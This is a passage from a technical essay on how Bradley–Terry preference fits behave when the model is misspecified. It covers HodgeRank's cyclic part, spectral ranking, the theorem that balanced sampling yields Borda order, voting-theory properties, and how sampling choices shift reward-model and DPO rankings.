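σ(r(B) − r(A)) + σ(r(B)) = 1.28.

The fitted scores are about 0.99 for A and 1.10 for B. The fit predicts that people choose B over A 53% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. Xing proved that the fit reverses the order of A and B when all the log odds are small, and noted that the reversal persists for log odds of the size used here.

| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability | Difference |
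|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| B over C | 88.0% | 75.1% | 12.9 points |
| C over A | 40.0% | 27.1% | 12.9 points |

The three differences are equal because the fit must match each item's total wins. If it gives A 12.9 too few wins against B, it must give A 12.9 too many against C, and the same holds for every item. Many other sets of comparison probabilities have the same totals. For example, people might choose A over B 34% of the time, B over C 62% and C over A 14%, which breaks the product rule in the opposite direction. The fit would return exactly the same scores for these data, again ranking B above A, but this time a majority would prefer B to A.

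B comes out ahead because of the comparisons with C. People choose B over C far more often than they choose A over C, and because C has a single score, the model can fit this difference only by scoring B above A. The direct comparison between A and B favors A, but not strongly enough to reverse the order. The best-fitting scores that reproduce the 60% for A over B would miss the other two pairs by about 18 percentage points each and raise the average KL divergence from 0.041 to 0.057 nats.

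Ranking B above A improves the fit only slightly. Forcing them to share a score would raise the average KL divergence from 0.0413 to 0.0421 nats. Regularisation narrows B's lead without reversing it, because the penalty treats the two items alike. With c = 0.025, the scores relative to C become 0.79 for A and 0.88 for B.

### Splitting the log odds

A linear approximation makes it easier to see which part of the data the fit discards. For small t, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4. Substituting this into the condition for each item turns the matching of wins into a matching of log odds:

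Σ w(a,b) × { ℓ(a,b) − [r(a) − r(b)] } ≈ 0, summed over a's opponents b.

These are the equations of weighted least squares, and they give the scores that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the observed log odds and the score differences. When all the log odds are small, the limiting scores are therefore close to the least-squares scores, and Xing shows that the gap shrinks with the cube of the largest log odds.

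In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), Jiang, Lim and colleagues use least squares directly as a ranking method, now usually called HodgeRank. It applies to any numerical measure of how much people prefer one item to another, including log odds. It splits the measurements into a potential part, which consists of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, whose weighted sum at every item is zero. The two parts are orthogonal, so their weighted sums of squares add up to that of the measurements.

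With equal weights on a triangle, the cyclic part is the cycle sum divided evenly among the three comparisons. In the three-item example it is 1.992/3 = 0.664 for each:

| Comparison | Log odds | Potential part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.259 | 0.664 |
| B over C | 1.992 | 1.328 | 0.664 |
| C over A | −0.405 | −1.070 | 0.664 |

The potential part corresponds to scores of 1.07 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C. Like maximum likelihood, least squares puts B first, but B's lead is more than twice as large. The cyclic part accounts for 31% of the sum of squares, compared with 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes.

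For larger collections, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part into a component that comes from triangles and one that comes from longer loops. They call the second component harmonic, and it can be present even when every triangle is consistent. Suppose people compare four items only in a ring, A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and choose the first item of each pair 60% of the time. The ring contains no triangles, yet the log odds around it add up to 1.62. Each item wins 60% of its comparisons with one neighbor and 40% with the other, so all four scores are equal and the whole pattern is harmonic.

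The distinction can help an analyst decide how much of a ranking to trust. Jiang and colleagues imagine many people ranking hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas together with caviar, foie gras and truffles. The group may have no consistent order within either set but still prefer the second set to the first. They suggest that if most of the cyclic part comes from triangles, the order of items far apart in the ranking is more reliable than the order of neighbours.

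They also use the size of the cyclic part to measure a ranking's validity, and say that if it is large, no reasonable overall ranking exists. The three-item example is a counterexample when the measurements are log odds, because nearly a third of its sum of squares is cyclic but its majority preferences do not form a cycle.

### The price of the cyclic part

The KL divergence between two probabilities that are close together is about ½q(1 − q) times the squared difference in their log odds. Near 50%, q(1 − q) is about 1/4, which gives the factor of one-eighth used earlier for the Chatbot Arena votes. Xing applies it to the discarded part:

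average KL divergence ≈ 1/8 × (weighted mean square of the cyclic part).

In the three-item example, the rule gives a loss of 0.664²/8 = 0.055 nats per comparison, while the exact loss is 0.041. The rule overstates the loss by a third because it sets q(1 − q) to 1/4, and the actual value falls below that as probabilities move away from 50%. The rule is more accurate on the Chatbot Arena data, where it gives 0.0038 bits and the exact loss is 0.0034.

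Guessing 50% for every comparison in the example gives an average loss of 0.693 nats. The best scores reduce this to 0.612, which is 0.041 above the 0.571 achieved by the true probabilities. The scores therefore achieve two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, but they still rank the majority's favourite second.

An even smaller loss would not guarantee the correct order. Suppose people choose A over B 51.2% of the time, A over C 51.2% and B over C 56.2%. The log odds here are about an eighth of those in Xing's example. The best-fitting scores lose only 0.00125 bits per comparison, roughly what Xing estimated for Chatbot Arena after correcting for noise, but they still place B above A. The average loss measures how well scores predict choices overall, but the order of two closely matched items can depend on a tiny part of that loss.

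### Methods that agree only when the model is true

If some scores match all the comparison probabilities, then with unlimited data maximum likelihood, least squares and several other methods all find them. When no scores match, each method converges to its own scores. Okahara and colleagues point out that comparing every pair equally often ensures that a misspecified fit recovers the potential part when measurements are on a continuous scale, but does not guarantee this when choices are binary. The binary fit minimises a distance between probabilities, which are a curved function of log odds. In the three-item example, B's score is 1.10 under maximum likelihood and 1.33 under least squares.

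Maximum likelihood and least squares can also rank the items differently. Suppose people choose B over A 55% of the time, A over C 99% and B over C 95%. B has the most wins, so maximum likelihood with equal weights puts it first. Least squares puts A first, because A does better than B against C by 1.65 in log odds, while B's lead over A in direct comparisons is only 0.20. Least squares is also hard to apply to near-certain outcomes in a finite dataset, since an item that wins every comparison against another has infinite observed log odds. Xing handled this in the Chatbot Arena data by adding half a win to each side.

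A third approach, the spectral method, imagines a marker that moves among the items. At each step it picks one of the other items at random and moves there with the probability that people choose that item over the current one. The share of time that the marker spends at each item, in the long run, is that item's strength. Moves into an item must balance moves out of it, so

Σ s(b) p(a,b) = s(a) × Σ p(b,a), with both sums over a's opponents b.

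Under a true Bradley–Terry model, s(b) p(a,b) = s(a) p(b,a) for every pair, and the method recovers the correct strengths. Otherwise, the two sides are guaranteed to be equal only when summed over all of an item's opponents. The method weights each win in proportion to the opponent's strength, whereas maximum likelihood gives every win the same credit in an item's total.

In the three-item example, the marker spends 42.9% of its time at A, 42.1% at B and 15.0% at C. B's best result is its 88% against C, where the marker rarely is, while A's 60% against B counts for much more. The spectral method therefore ranks A first, in agreement with the majority, although by a very small margin. The logarithms of the strengths, with C again at 0, can be set beside the scores from the other two methods:

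| Method | Three-item example: A | Three-item example: B | 55/99/95 example: A | 55/99/95 example: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.99 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.53 |
| Least squares | 1.07 | 1.33 | 3.98 | 3.56 |
| Spectral | 1.05 | 1.03 | 3.35 | 3.50 |

None of the three methods corrects the others. The spectral method agrees with the majority between A and B in both examples, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general, and its score gap of 0.02 in the three-item example poorly reflects a 60% preference.

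*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) studies how far data must depart from the model before the spectral ranking disagrees with the ranking by Borda count, which is the sum of an item's probabilities of beating each item in the collection. The paper shows that, for n items, a departure of order 1/√n can be enough for the two rankings to order a pair of items differently. Up to constant factors, the departure is the root-mean-square difference between the actual probabilities and the nearest ones that satisfy the model. Makur and Singh call the spectral ranking the "BTL ranking", but it is not the maximum likelihood ranking, which matches the Borda ranking exactly when people compare all pairs equally often. In that case, the result shows that the spectral ranking can differ from both.

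A small average departure can hide large errors for a few items. Suppose that among 100 items, every comparison involving either of two items departs from the model by 10 points, and all other comparisons fit perfectly. The root-mean-square departure over all pairs is then 2 points.

The reversal is more limited than the rate suggests, though. In Makur and Singh's construction, the difference between the two items' Borda counts stays constant as n grows. Each count adds up n probabilities, so the difference in average win rate shrinks like 1/n, and the reversed items are nearly tied on average win rate. The departure may also be hard to detect, which is more worrying. With k comparisons of each pair, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk). For a fixed k, this shrinks at the same rate as the departure that can reverse the two orders. Data could therefore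 barely fail a test of the model, or even pass it, while two standard methods disagree about which of two items is better.

### What robust standard errors repair

Standard errors for a Bradley–Terry fit are usually calculated as if the model were true, with the variance of each choice set to q(1 − q), where q is the fitted probability. White showed that the standard tests become invalid when the model is false, and gave more general statistics that remain valid. Robust standard errors, as they are now known, use the observed variation in the data instead.

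In the three-item example, B's score is 0.116 higher than A's. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the usual standard error of this difference is 0.054, and the robust one is 0.052 if the number of comparisons per pair is fixed in advance. The difference is more than two standard errors from zero using either one, and would be about seven with 10,000 comparisons per pair. More data would make the analyst more certain that B's limiting score is higher than A's, even though people choose A over B 60% of the time.

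Robust standard errors correct the estimate of how precisely the data determine the limiting scores. They do not change those scores, and they do not account for how the scores would shift if a new study compared the pairs in different proportions. If each annotator makes many comparisons, the analyst should also group the data by annotator, because comparisons by the same person may not be independent. Otherwise, even the robust standard errors may be too small.

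White also developed tests for misspecification, based on the fact that the two ways of estimating the variance agree in the limit when the model is true. But agreement is only weak evidence that the model is true. In the example, the two standard errors are almost identical although the fit misses every comparison probability by 13 points. Comparing fitted with observed probabilities pair by pair reveals the misfit far more clearly, since with 1,000 comparisons per pair, each miss is at least eight standard errors from zero.

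## Why equal sampling ranks items by average win rate

When every item has its own free score, a Bradley–Terry fit uses the comparison probabilities only through each item's share of the wins. If people compare every pair equally often, that share is proportional to the item's Borda score, the average probability that people choose it over an opponent drawn from the pool. For n items,

B(a) = Σ p(a,b) / (n − 1), summed over the other items b.

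Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit then ranks the items by Borda score, meaning r(a) > r(b) exactly when B(a) > B(b). The theorem doesn't assume that the comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model, so this ranking holds even when no scores can match the data.

### The proof

With equal weights, matching each item's expected wins to its actual wins means that

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a,b) = (n − 1) B(a), with both sums over the other items b.

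The first sum leaves out a itself, so it runs over a slightly different set of opponents for each item. Adding σ(r(a) − r(a)) = 1/2 to both sides removes this difference. Let

F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)), summed over all n items.

Then F(r(a)) = (n − 1) B(a) + 1/2 for every item a. F is the same function for every item, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So an item with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score, and items with equal Borda scores have equal fitted scores. This version of the proof follows *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of links between voting theory and the training of language models.

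In the three-item example, the numbers are:

| Item | Chosen over the other two | Borda score | F at the fitted score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| B | 40% and 88% | 0.64 | 1.78 | 1.10 |
| C | 40% and 12% | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0 |

B leads A in the fit because the two percentages in B's row have a higher average than the two in A's.

### Earlier forms of the result

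Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual wins equal to expected wins back to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry found it independently, as did Ford, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it in papers on tournament rankings. According to Halpern and colleagues, all of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson, Dandurova and others came closest to the present theorem in a 2009 paper that compared Borda voting with Zermelo's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results for a setting without hidden context.

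In a balanced design, where every pair is compared equally often, the win totals are sufficient statistics for the scores, so the rest of the table adds no information about the scores if the model is true. The rest can still contain real patterns when the model is false, such as the majority preference for A over B.

### What the theorem requires

The first condition is balanced sampling. The proof works when every pair is compared equally often. It also works when a developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same source, which is how Halpern and colleagues state the theorem. The Borda score then weights each opponent by how often the source produces it. Under other sampling patterns, an item's win total also depends on which opponents it was compared with, and the fitted order can differ from the Borda order.

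The second condition is that each item has its own free score. A neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score usually changes others, and the fit no longer has to match every item's wins.

The fit ranks the items exactly by their observed wins whenever the dataset contains the same number of comparisons for every pair, even if the dataset is finite. The third condition, unlimited data, only ensures that the observed win rates converge to the true Borda scores.

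Regularising the fit with a penalty on squared scores does not change the order, because the penalty adds a multiple of t to F(t) and the sum still increases with t. The penalty also extends the theorem to datasets where the fit would otherwise have no finite solution.

Ranking by average win rate depends on the logistic curve. With Thurstone's normal curve, maximum likelihood weights wins differently depending on their fitted probability, so win totals no longer determine the scores, and the fitted order can differ from the Borda order.

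When all pairs are sampled equally often and the scores are unconstrained, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items in Borda order however badly the model fits, because the proof places no restriction on the comparison probabilities. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, is therefore right to warn that the connection with Borda scores breaks down if pairs are sampled unevenly, but its warning that the connection also breaks down if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong is too strong.

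### The order without the gaps

The theorem determines which of two items gets the higher Bradley–Terry score, but not by how much. The function F depends on the scores of all the items in the pool, so the same difference in Borda score can correspond to very different gaps in Bradley–Terry score. In a large pool where almost all the items are equally strong, an item that wins 51% of its comparisons has a Bradley–Terry score 0.04 above that of an item that wins 50%, while the gap between items that win 99% and 98% is 0.70.

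These gaps matter because the last step of RLHF uses them. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), up to a common factor. Halpern and colleagues point out that the response with the highest Borda score therefore gets the largest boost relative to the starting model. The size of the boost depends on the scores and on β. In the three-item example with β = 0.1, the policy boosts B about three times as much as A, although B's Borda score is only 7% higher.

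*Aggregation* overlooks this distinction when it claims that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, increases the probability of each response in proportion to its Borda score. Under the theorem's conditions, the increases have the same order as the Borda scores but are not generally proportional to them.

### Hidden context as votes

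The theorem also shows how a fit combines different annotators, instructions or moods. Suppose that each comparison takes place in some hidden context z, and that every pair gets the same mix of contexts. The comparison probability p(a,b) is then an average over contexts, and the Borda score is an average of comparison probabilities over opponents. The order of averaging makes no difference, so

B(a) = average over z of B_z(a),

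where B_z(a) is the average win rate of a in context z. Each context in effect votes on the items, with a weight equal to its share of the comparisons.

If a rater always chooses the item they value more, B_z(a) is the share of the other items that they value less than a. It depends on where a falls in their ranking, but not on how strong their preferences are. A rater who finds one response slightly better than another and a rater who finds it vastly better contribute the same amount if they rank all the items in the same order.

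Raters who choose inconsistently have less influence on the ranking. Raters who choose at random give every item a win rate of 0.5, which narrows the differences between items' averages but cannot change their order. Suppose one group of raters chooses the first of two responses 95% of the time, and an equally large group chooses the second 70% of the time. The first response wins 62.5% of all comparisons because the first group is more consistent. That group may care more about the choice, or it may be more careful.

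Instructions work the same way. Suppose raters compare three responses to a risky request: a full answer, a guarded answer and a refusal. Raters told to judge helpfulness rank them in that order, and raters told to judge harmlessness rank them in reverse. If 60% of the comparisons of every pair use the helpfulness instruction, the Borda scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the full answer comes first. If only 40% do, the refusal comes first. The ranking therefore depends on how the developer divides the labelling budget between the instructions, even if nobody meant that division as a judgement about how much each goal matters. Likewise, if one person is impatient during a third of their comparisons, their impatient preferences get a third of their weight in the ranking.

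This result assumes that every pair gets the same mix of contexts. If one group of annotators judges some pairs and another group judges the rest, the fit still follows the Borda scores from the pooled data, but those scores are no longer averages over one population. *Aggregation* makes a similar point about pipelines that draw on several pools of annotators.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in a synthetic experiment. The items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the hidden context is a fair coin flip. An item below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number, whatever the coin shows. An item at or above 0.8 has a utility of twice its number if the coin lands heads and zero if it lands tails. In each comparison, the simulated person picks the item with the higher utility, but the model's data don't include the coin flip.

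An item x below 0.8 beats every smaller number. It also beats the top fifth of the pool when the coin lands tails, which adds 0.1 to its average, so its Borda score is x + 0.1. An item x at or above 0.8 beats every smaller number when the coin lands heads. When the coin lands tails, it ties with the rest of the top fifth and loses to almost everything else, so its Borda score is (x + 0.1)/2.

The Borda score therefore rises to 0.9 just below x = 0.8, drops to 0.45 at x = 0.8, and reaches only 0.55 at x = 1. An item's utility averaged over the coin is always x, so the item at 1 has the highest average utility, yet its Borda score equals that of the item at 0.45. It beats the item at 0.79 in half of their direct comparisons, but the item at 0.79 has a Borda score of 0.89. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the utilities learned by ordinary preference learning agreed closely with the Borda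 scores and diverged from average utility.

### Properties inherited from Borda voting

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule in eighteenth-century France. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below it. A ranking of n candidates determines the winner of every pairwise comparison, so each point is a pairwise win. A candidate's Borda score is its average points per voter divided by n − 1. The fit therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as Borda's rule.

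The ranking respects unanimous preferences. If every rater has a consistent ranking and places a above b, then for each rater a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has the higher Borda score. This also holds when raters make random errors, provided each rater's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a scores higher than b.

If people's choices are inconsistent, the fit can reverse a unanimous choice between two items. Suppose people always choose a over b, always choose b over c and d, and always choose c and d over a. Then b beats two of its three opponents and a beats only one, so the fit ranks b above a.

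Ranking by average win rate can overrule majorities. In the mixed-taste population behind the three-item example, 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank it last. A is the first choice of more than half of them, so majority consistency requires a rule to place it first. A also beats each rival in a pairwise majority vote, so Condorcet consistency requires the same. Pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to return the one ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority, and A heads that ranking. Borda's rule places B first, which violates all three of these standard criteria.

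B wins because few people dislike it. Only 7% of this population rank it last, compared with 40% for A. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, which may be desirable when a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer. They also report the classic objection that the rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

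With more items, Borda's rule can overrule a larger majority. A ranking that places a above b gives a at least one more point than b, while a ranking that places b above a gives b at most n − 1 more points than a. So b can outscore a only if fewer than (n − 1)/n of the raters prefer a, which is two-thirds for three items and 90% for ten. For example, with ten items, if 89% of raters place a directly above b and 11% rank b first and a last, b scores slightly higher.

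A majority winner, meaning an item that beats every rival more than half the time, also can't rank last. Its Borda score is above 0.5, and Borda scores always average exactly 0.5 because every comparison produces one win and one loss. For the same reason, an item that loses every pairwise majority vote can't rank first.

Like the fit, Borda's rule violates Arrow's IIA, but it satisfies a weaker condition given in *Aggregation*. If every voter places a and b in the same order in two sets of rankings, with the same number of items between them, then a cannot win under one set while b wins under the other. In any ranking, the difference in points between a and b is one more than the number of items between them. Borda's rule therefore treats distance in the ranking as a sign of how strong a preference is, although the distance also depends on which other items are in the pool.

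Annotators can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. In the population above, 53% of people rank A first, B second and C third. Suppose some of them, 9% of the whole population, claim to prefer C to B but answer truthfully about A. The share choosing B over C then falls from 88% to 79%, which lowers B's Borda score from 0.64 to 0.595 and puts their favourite, A, in first place with 0.60.

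A single annotator among hundreds has little power to change the ranking by answering dishonestly, and would need to know which rival to vote against. But anyone who supplies many comparisons and cares about the result has a reason to answer strategically. Voting rules other than Borda's can also reward dishonesty. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial rule that always picks one winner, and under which at least three candidates could win, is open to strategic voting.

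Siththaranjan and colleagues show that changing the fitting method allows only a limited choice of voting rules, because pairwise shares omit much of the information in full rankings. Suppose one voter ranks three items b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every comparison between two items is tied. If the voters instead rank them a, b, c and c, b, a, every comparison is still tied, but a is now one voter's first choice, whereas before it was nobody's. No fitting method can therefore count first choices using pairwise data alone. Among rules that award points for each position in a ranking, only Borda's, up to rescaling, can be computed from pairwise shares. Rules that count pairwise majorities can also be computed from them.

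### When each pair has only one label

Reward models can overrule majorities, yet RLHF works well. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this is because the training data usually have a special structure. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and their answers may form cycles. The paper proves that, under this condition, reward modelling satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

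This follows from the Borda theorem, since the fit ranks responses by their observed Borda scores. With one answer per pair, every observed share is 0 or 1, so a response's observed Borda score is the fraction of opponents it beat. A response that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at most n − 2. If the answers form a complete ranking, the win counts in ranked order are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0. In both cases some response wins all its comparisons, so the fit needs a penalty to keep the scores finite, but the penalty does not affect the order.

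However, the majority in this result is a majority of the recorded answers, and with one answer per pair it consists of a single person. It need not agree with the majority of the population. For the three-item example, the chances of each outcome depend on how many independent comparisons of each pair the dataset contains:

| Comparisons per pair | A alone in first place | B alone in first place | C alone in first place | Tie for first place |
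|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 35% | 5% | 24% |
| 100 | 23% | 74% | 0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

With one comparison per pair, the fit always agrees with the recorded majorities, but the population's favourite comes first only 36% of the time. More comparisons make the result more reliable and the favourite less likely to come first, because observed win rates approach the Borda scores. The single-label condition therefore doesn't ensure that the ranking agrees with the preferences of the population's majority.

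The condition is a fairly plausible description of how developers collect data. Xiao and colleagues point out that a second annotator for each comparison would roughly double the cost. They also cite OpenAI's published procedure, in which an annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, yielding between 6 and 36 comparisons. But if one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the data for that prompt contain no disagreement, and the fit merely reproduces that person's ranking.

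The condition fails where many people judge the same pair, as in the Chatbot Arena data. It may also fail in effect when each pair has only one label, because a reward model that treats similar prompts alike has to fit different people's labels for those prompts together, much as if those people had judged the same pair. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of cost constraints, and advise care if developers start collecting several labels per comparison.

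The single-label condition also weakens the protection for unanimous preferences. If the recorded answers are a over b, b over c and c over a, all three responses get the same score, even though the only recorded comparison of a and b favours a.

For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair and then fitting the scores to the winners. If every pair is included, the fit ranks responses by the number of pairwise majorities they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the three-item example, A wins two majorities, B one and C none, so A ranks first. If every annotator has a complete ranking, the method satisfies all three majority criteria and respects unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majority votes before training.

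A majority among a few annotators can differ from the majority in the population. In the three-item example with three labels per pair, A would win the majority in both of its pairs only 42% of the time, so the method needs many labels per pair to identify A reliably. The method also ignores the size of each majority, since an item gets the same credit for winning 51% of the votes as for winning 99%.

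## How the choice and frequency of pairs change the scores

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their average win rate when every pair gets the same number of comparisons, but few datasets are balanced this way. Chess sites match players of similar strength, leaderboards sample some language models more than others, and reward-model datasets contain whatever responses a model generated. When the Bradley–Terry model is false, these choices change the scores that the fit approaches as data grows, and sometimes the order of the items.

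### Reweighting the three-item example

In the three-item example (60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 88% for B over C), B has the highest score when people compare all pairs equally often. Suppose these probabilities stay fixed, but people compare A with B w times as often as each of the other two pairs.

To find the value of w at which the lead changes hands, start by forcing A and B to share a score. The best shared score gives each of them a 74% chance of beating C, the average of 60% and 88%, and a 50% chance of beating the other. A does 10 points better than this against B and 14 points worse against C, so A's wins exceed the fit's prediction by

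0.10w − 0.14.

If this is positive, raising A's score above B's improves the fit. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so A's score is also higher than B's at that peak. A therefore scores higher than B when w is above 1.4 and lower when w is below 1.4. At the threshold, A–B comparisons make up 41% of the total instead of a third.

| A–B comparisons for each comparison of the other pairs | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
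|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Very many | 1.26 | 0.85 | 0 |

If the A–C and B–C pairs have different weights, u and v, the same steps show that A leads when w(1/u + 1/v) > 2.8. An analyst can therefore also put A first by collecting fewer comparisons with C. A leads if either pair involving C has less than 56% of the weight of each of the other two pairs.

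The fit still has to match each item's total wins. In a loop of three items, this means that each pair's weight times the size of the fit's error on it is the same for all three pairs, so the fit is closest on the pairs compared most often. At w = 1.4, where A–B has 1.4 times the weight of each other pair, the fit misses the A–B probability by 10 percentage points and the other two by 14.

This also limits how far reweighting can move the scores. A's lead over B lies between −1.59, the value implied by their results against C, and 0.41, the log odds from their direct comparisons. A's lead over C lies between 0.41 and 2.40, and B's lead over C between 0 and 1.99. No choice of weights can put C above A or B.

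### Leaving out a pair

If people never compare one of the three pairs, the remaining two form a tree, and some set of scores matches the data exactly. The result depends on which pair is missing:

| Missing pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Fitted probability for the missing pair | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 2.40 | 1.99 | 0 | A over C: 92% | 60% |
| B–C | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | B over C: 50% | 88% |
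| A–B | 0.41 | 1.99 | 0 | A over B: 17% | 60% |

The first dataset gives the order A, B, C. In the second, A scores higher than B and C, which tie. In the third, B scores 1.59 higher than A. The model fits each dataset perfectly, so none of the three reveals the violation.

Evaluators of language models create such designs when they save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, or anchor. The table's three rows show what an evaluator would get with B, A and C, respectively, as the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and compares the rankings from nine anchors with the ranking from comparing every pair. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from 0.913 to 0.957. Without ties, this means that 2% to 4% of model pairs changed order. The anchor-based rankings agreed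 less with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with a tau of only 0.43 to 0.51, so the choice among these anchors caused much less disagreement than whatever separated the automated rankings from the human one.

If a Bradley–Terry model is true, the weights affect the precision of the fit but not its limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then recovers the true probability for every pair that people compare, however often they compare it. For example, if three items have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the first leads the third by 1.386 in log strength. With 3,000 comparisons split equally among the pairs, the standard error of this gap is 0.061. If the first and third never meet and each of the other pairs gets 1,500 comparisons, the standard error rises to 0.077, but the estimate still converges to 1.386. In the earlier example with items A, B and C, where the model is false, the same two designs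 give gaps between A and C of 0.99 and 2.40.

An analyst whose data contain loops can check the Bradley–Terry model by refitting the scores with different weights on the pairs. If the scores change by more than sampling error can explain, a single Bradley–Terry model does not describe the data.

### When both items come from one distribution

Developers often have a language model generate both responses to a prompt independently. Let μ(a) be the probability that it generates response a. The weight of a pair is then proportional to μ(a)μ(b). Dividing the condition on a's wins by μ(a) gives

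Σ μ(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ μ(b) p(a,b), with both sums over the other items b.

The rest of the proof for equal sampling carries over, except that the term added to both sides is μ(a)/2, which counts a comparison of a with itself as half a win. The fit therefore ranks items by the weighted Borda score,

B_μ(a) = Σ μ(b) p(a,b), summed over all items b, with p(a,a) = 1/2.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves the result for any design in which each player has a number and the probability that two players are matched is the product of their numbers. Equal sampling is the special case in which all the numbers are the same.

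Counting each self-comparison as half a win can decide the order. Suppose the model generates A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. A wins 60% of its comparisons against other items and B wins 56%. The fit still puts B first, because B's weighted Borda score is 0.554 and A's is 0.540. The plain win rates don't predict this order because B often faces A, an opponent that A's own win rate leaves out.

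Subtracting one weighted Borda score from another shows exactly when sampling matters:

B_μ(a) − B_μ(b) = Σ μ(k) [p(a,k) − p(b,k)], summed over all items k.

In the three-item example, A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's when the opponent is A, 10 points higher when it is B, and 28 points lower when it is C. A therefore ranks above B if 0.10 × [1 − μ(C)] exceeds 0.28 × μ(C), which happens when the model generates C less than 26.3% of the time. How the remaining probability is split between A and B doesn't matter. This rule covers every three-item design that gives each pair some weight, because some μ always reproduces the three pair weights.

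If a does at least as well as b against every opponent, no choice of μ can give b a higher score than a. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the higher-ranked item in every pair meets this condition. Sampling from a single distribution therefore cannot reverse the order of any two items, though the choice of μ can still change the gaps between their scores.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, reach the same conclusion for identity preference optimization (IPO), a training method that multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential function of its weighted Borda score. They also construct comparison probabilities that violate strong stochastic transitivity but have perfectly ordered majorities, and show that the choice of μ can then put the majority favourite in any position except last. Whenever one response beats all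 the others by a majority, some μ puts it first, and their proof finds one by giving more weight to the responses that people prefer. However, no fixed μ does this for every set of responses, and for some sets with ordered majorities no μ recovers the whole order.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective reveals the reward, up to a constant, through

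r(a) = β ln[policy(a) / starting model(a)].

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood and adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. This is the same fit with the scores written in terms of the policy, so the same rule applies. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that with unlimited data, the ratio of the policy to the starting model ranks responses by weighted Borda score. The optimal policy therefore depends on how the developer sampled the responses, even with infinite data that covers all of them.

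Their example has two equally common types of rater, each of whom follows a Bradley–Terry model:

| Response | Reward for the first type | Reward for the second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

When responses 1 and 2 are equally common, DPO ranks response 2 above response 1 if response 3 makes up less than 3.7% of the samples, and ranks response 1 higher if it makes up more. The threshold is this low because raters choose response 2 over response 1 only 50.2% of the time, while response 1's win rate against response 3 is 5.4 points higher than response 2's. In the three-item example, the share of C can overturn even a 60% majority.

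Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group values each answer option, then calculated weighted Borda scores. Some departure from uniform sampling changes the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. For half of the 306, changing the ranking takes a total variation distance of less than 0.23, which means moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others. In the three-item example, moving 7% is enough.

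These figures come from a model, since the respondents chose from a list of answers and never compared options in pairs. Shirali and colleagues also assumed that everyone in a political group has the same rewards. The result suggests that ordinary differences in opinion can make a ranking depend on how pairs are sampled, although for most of the questions they examined, the answers keep the same order under any sampling distribution.

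### When items face different opponents

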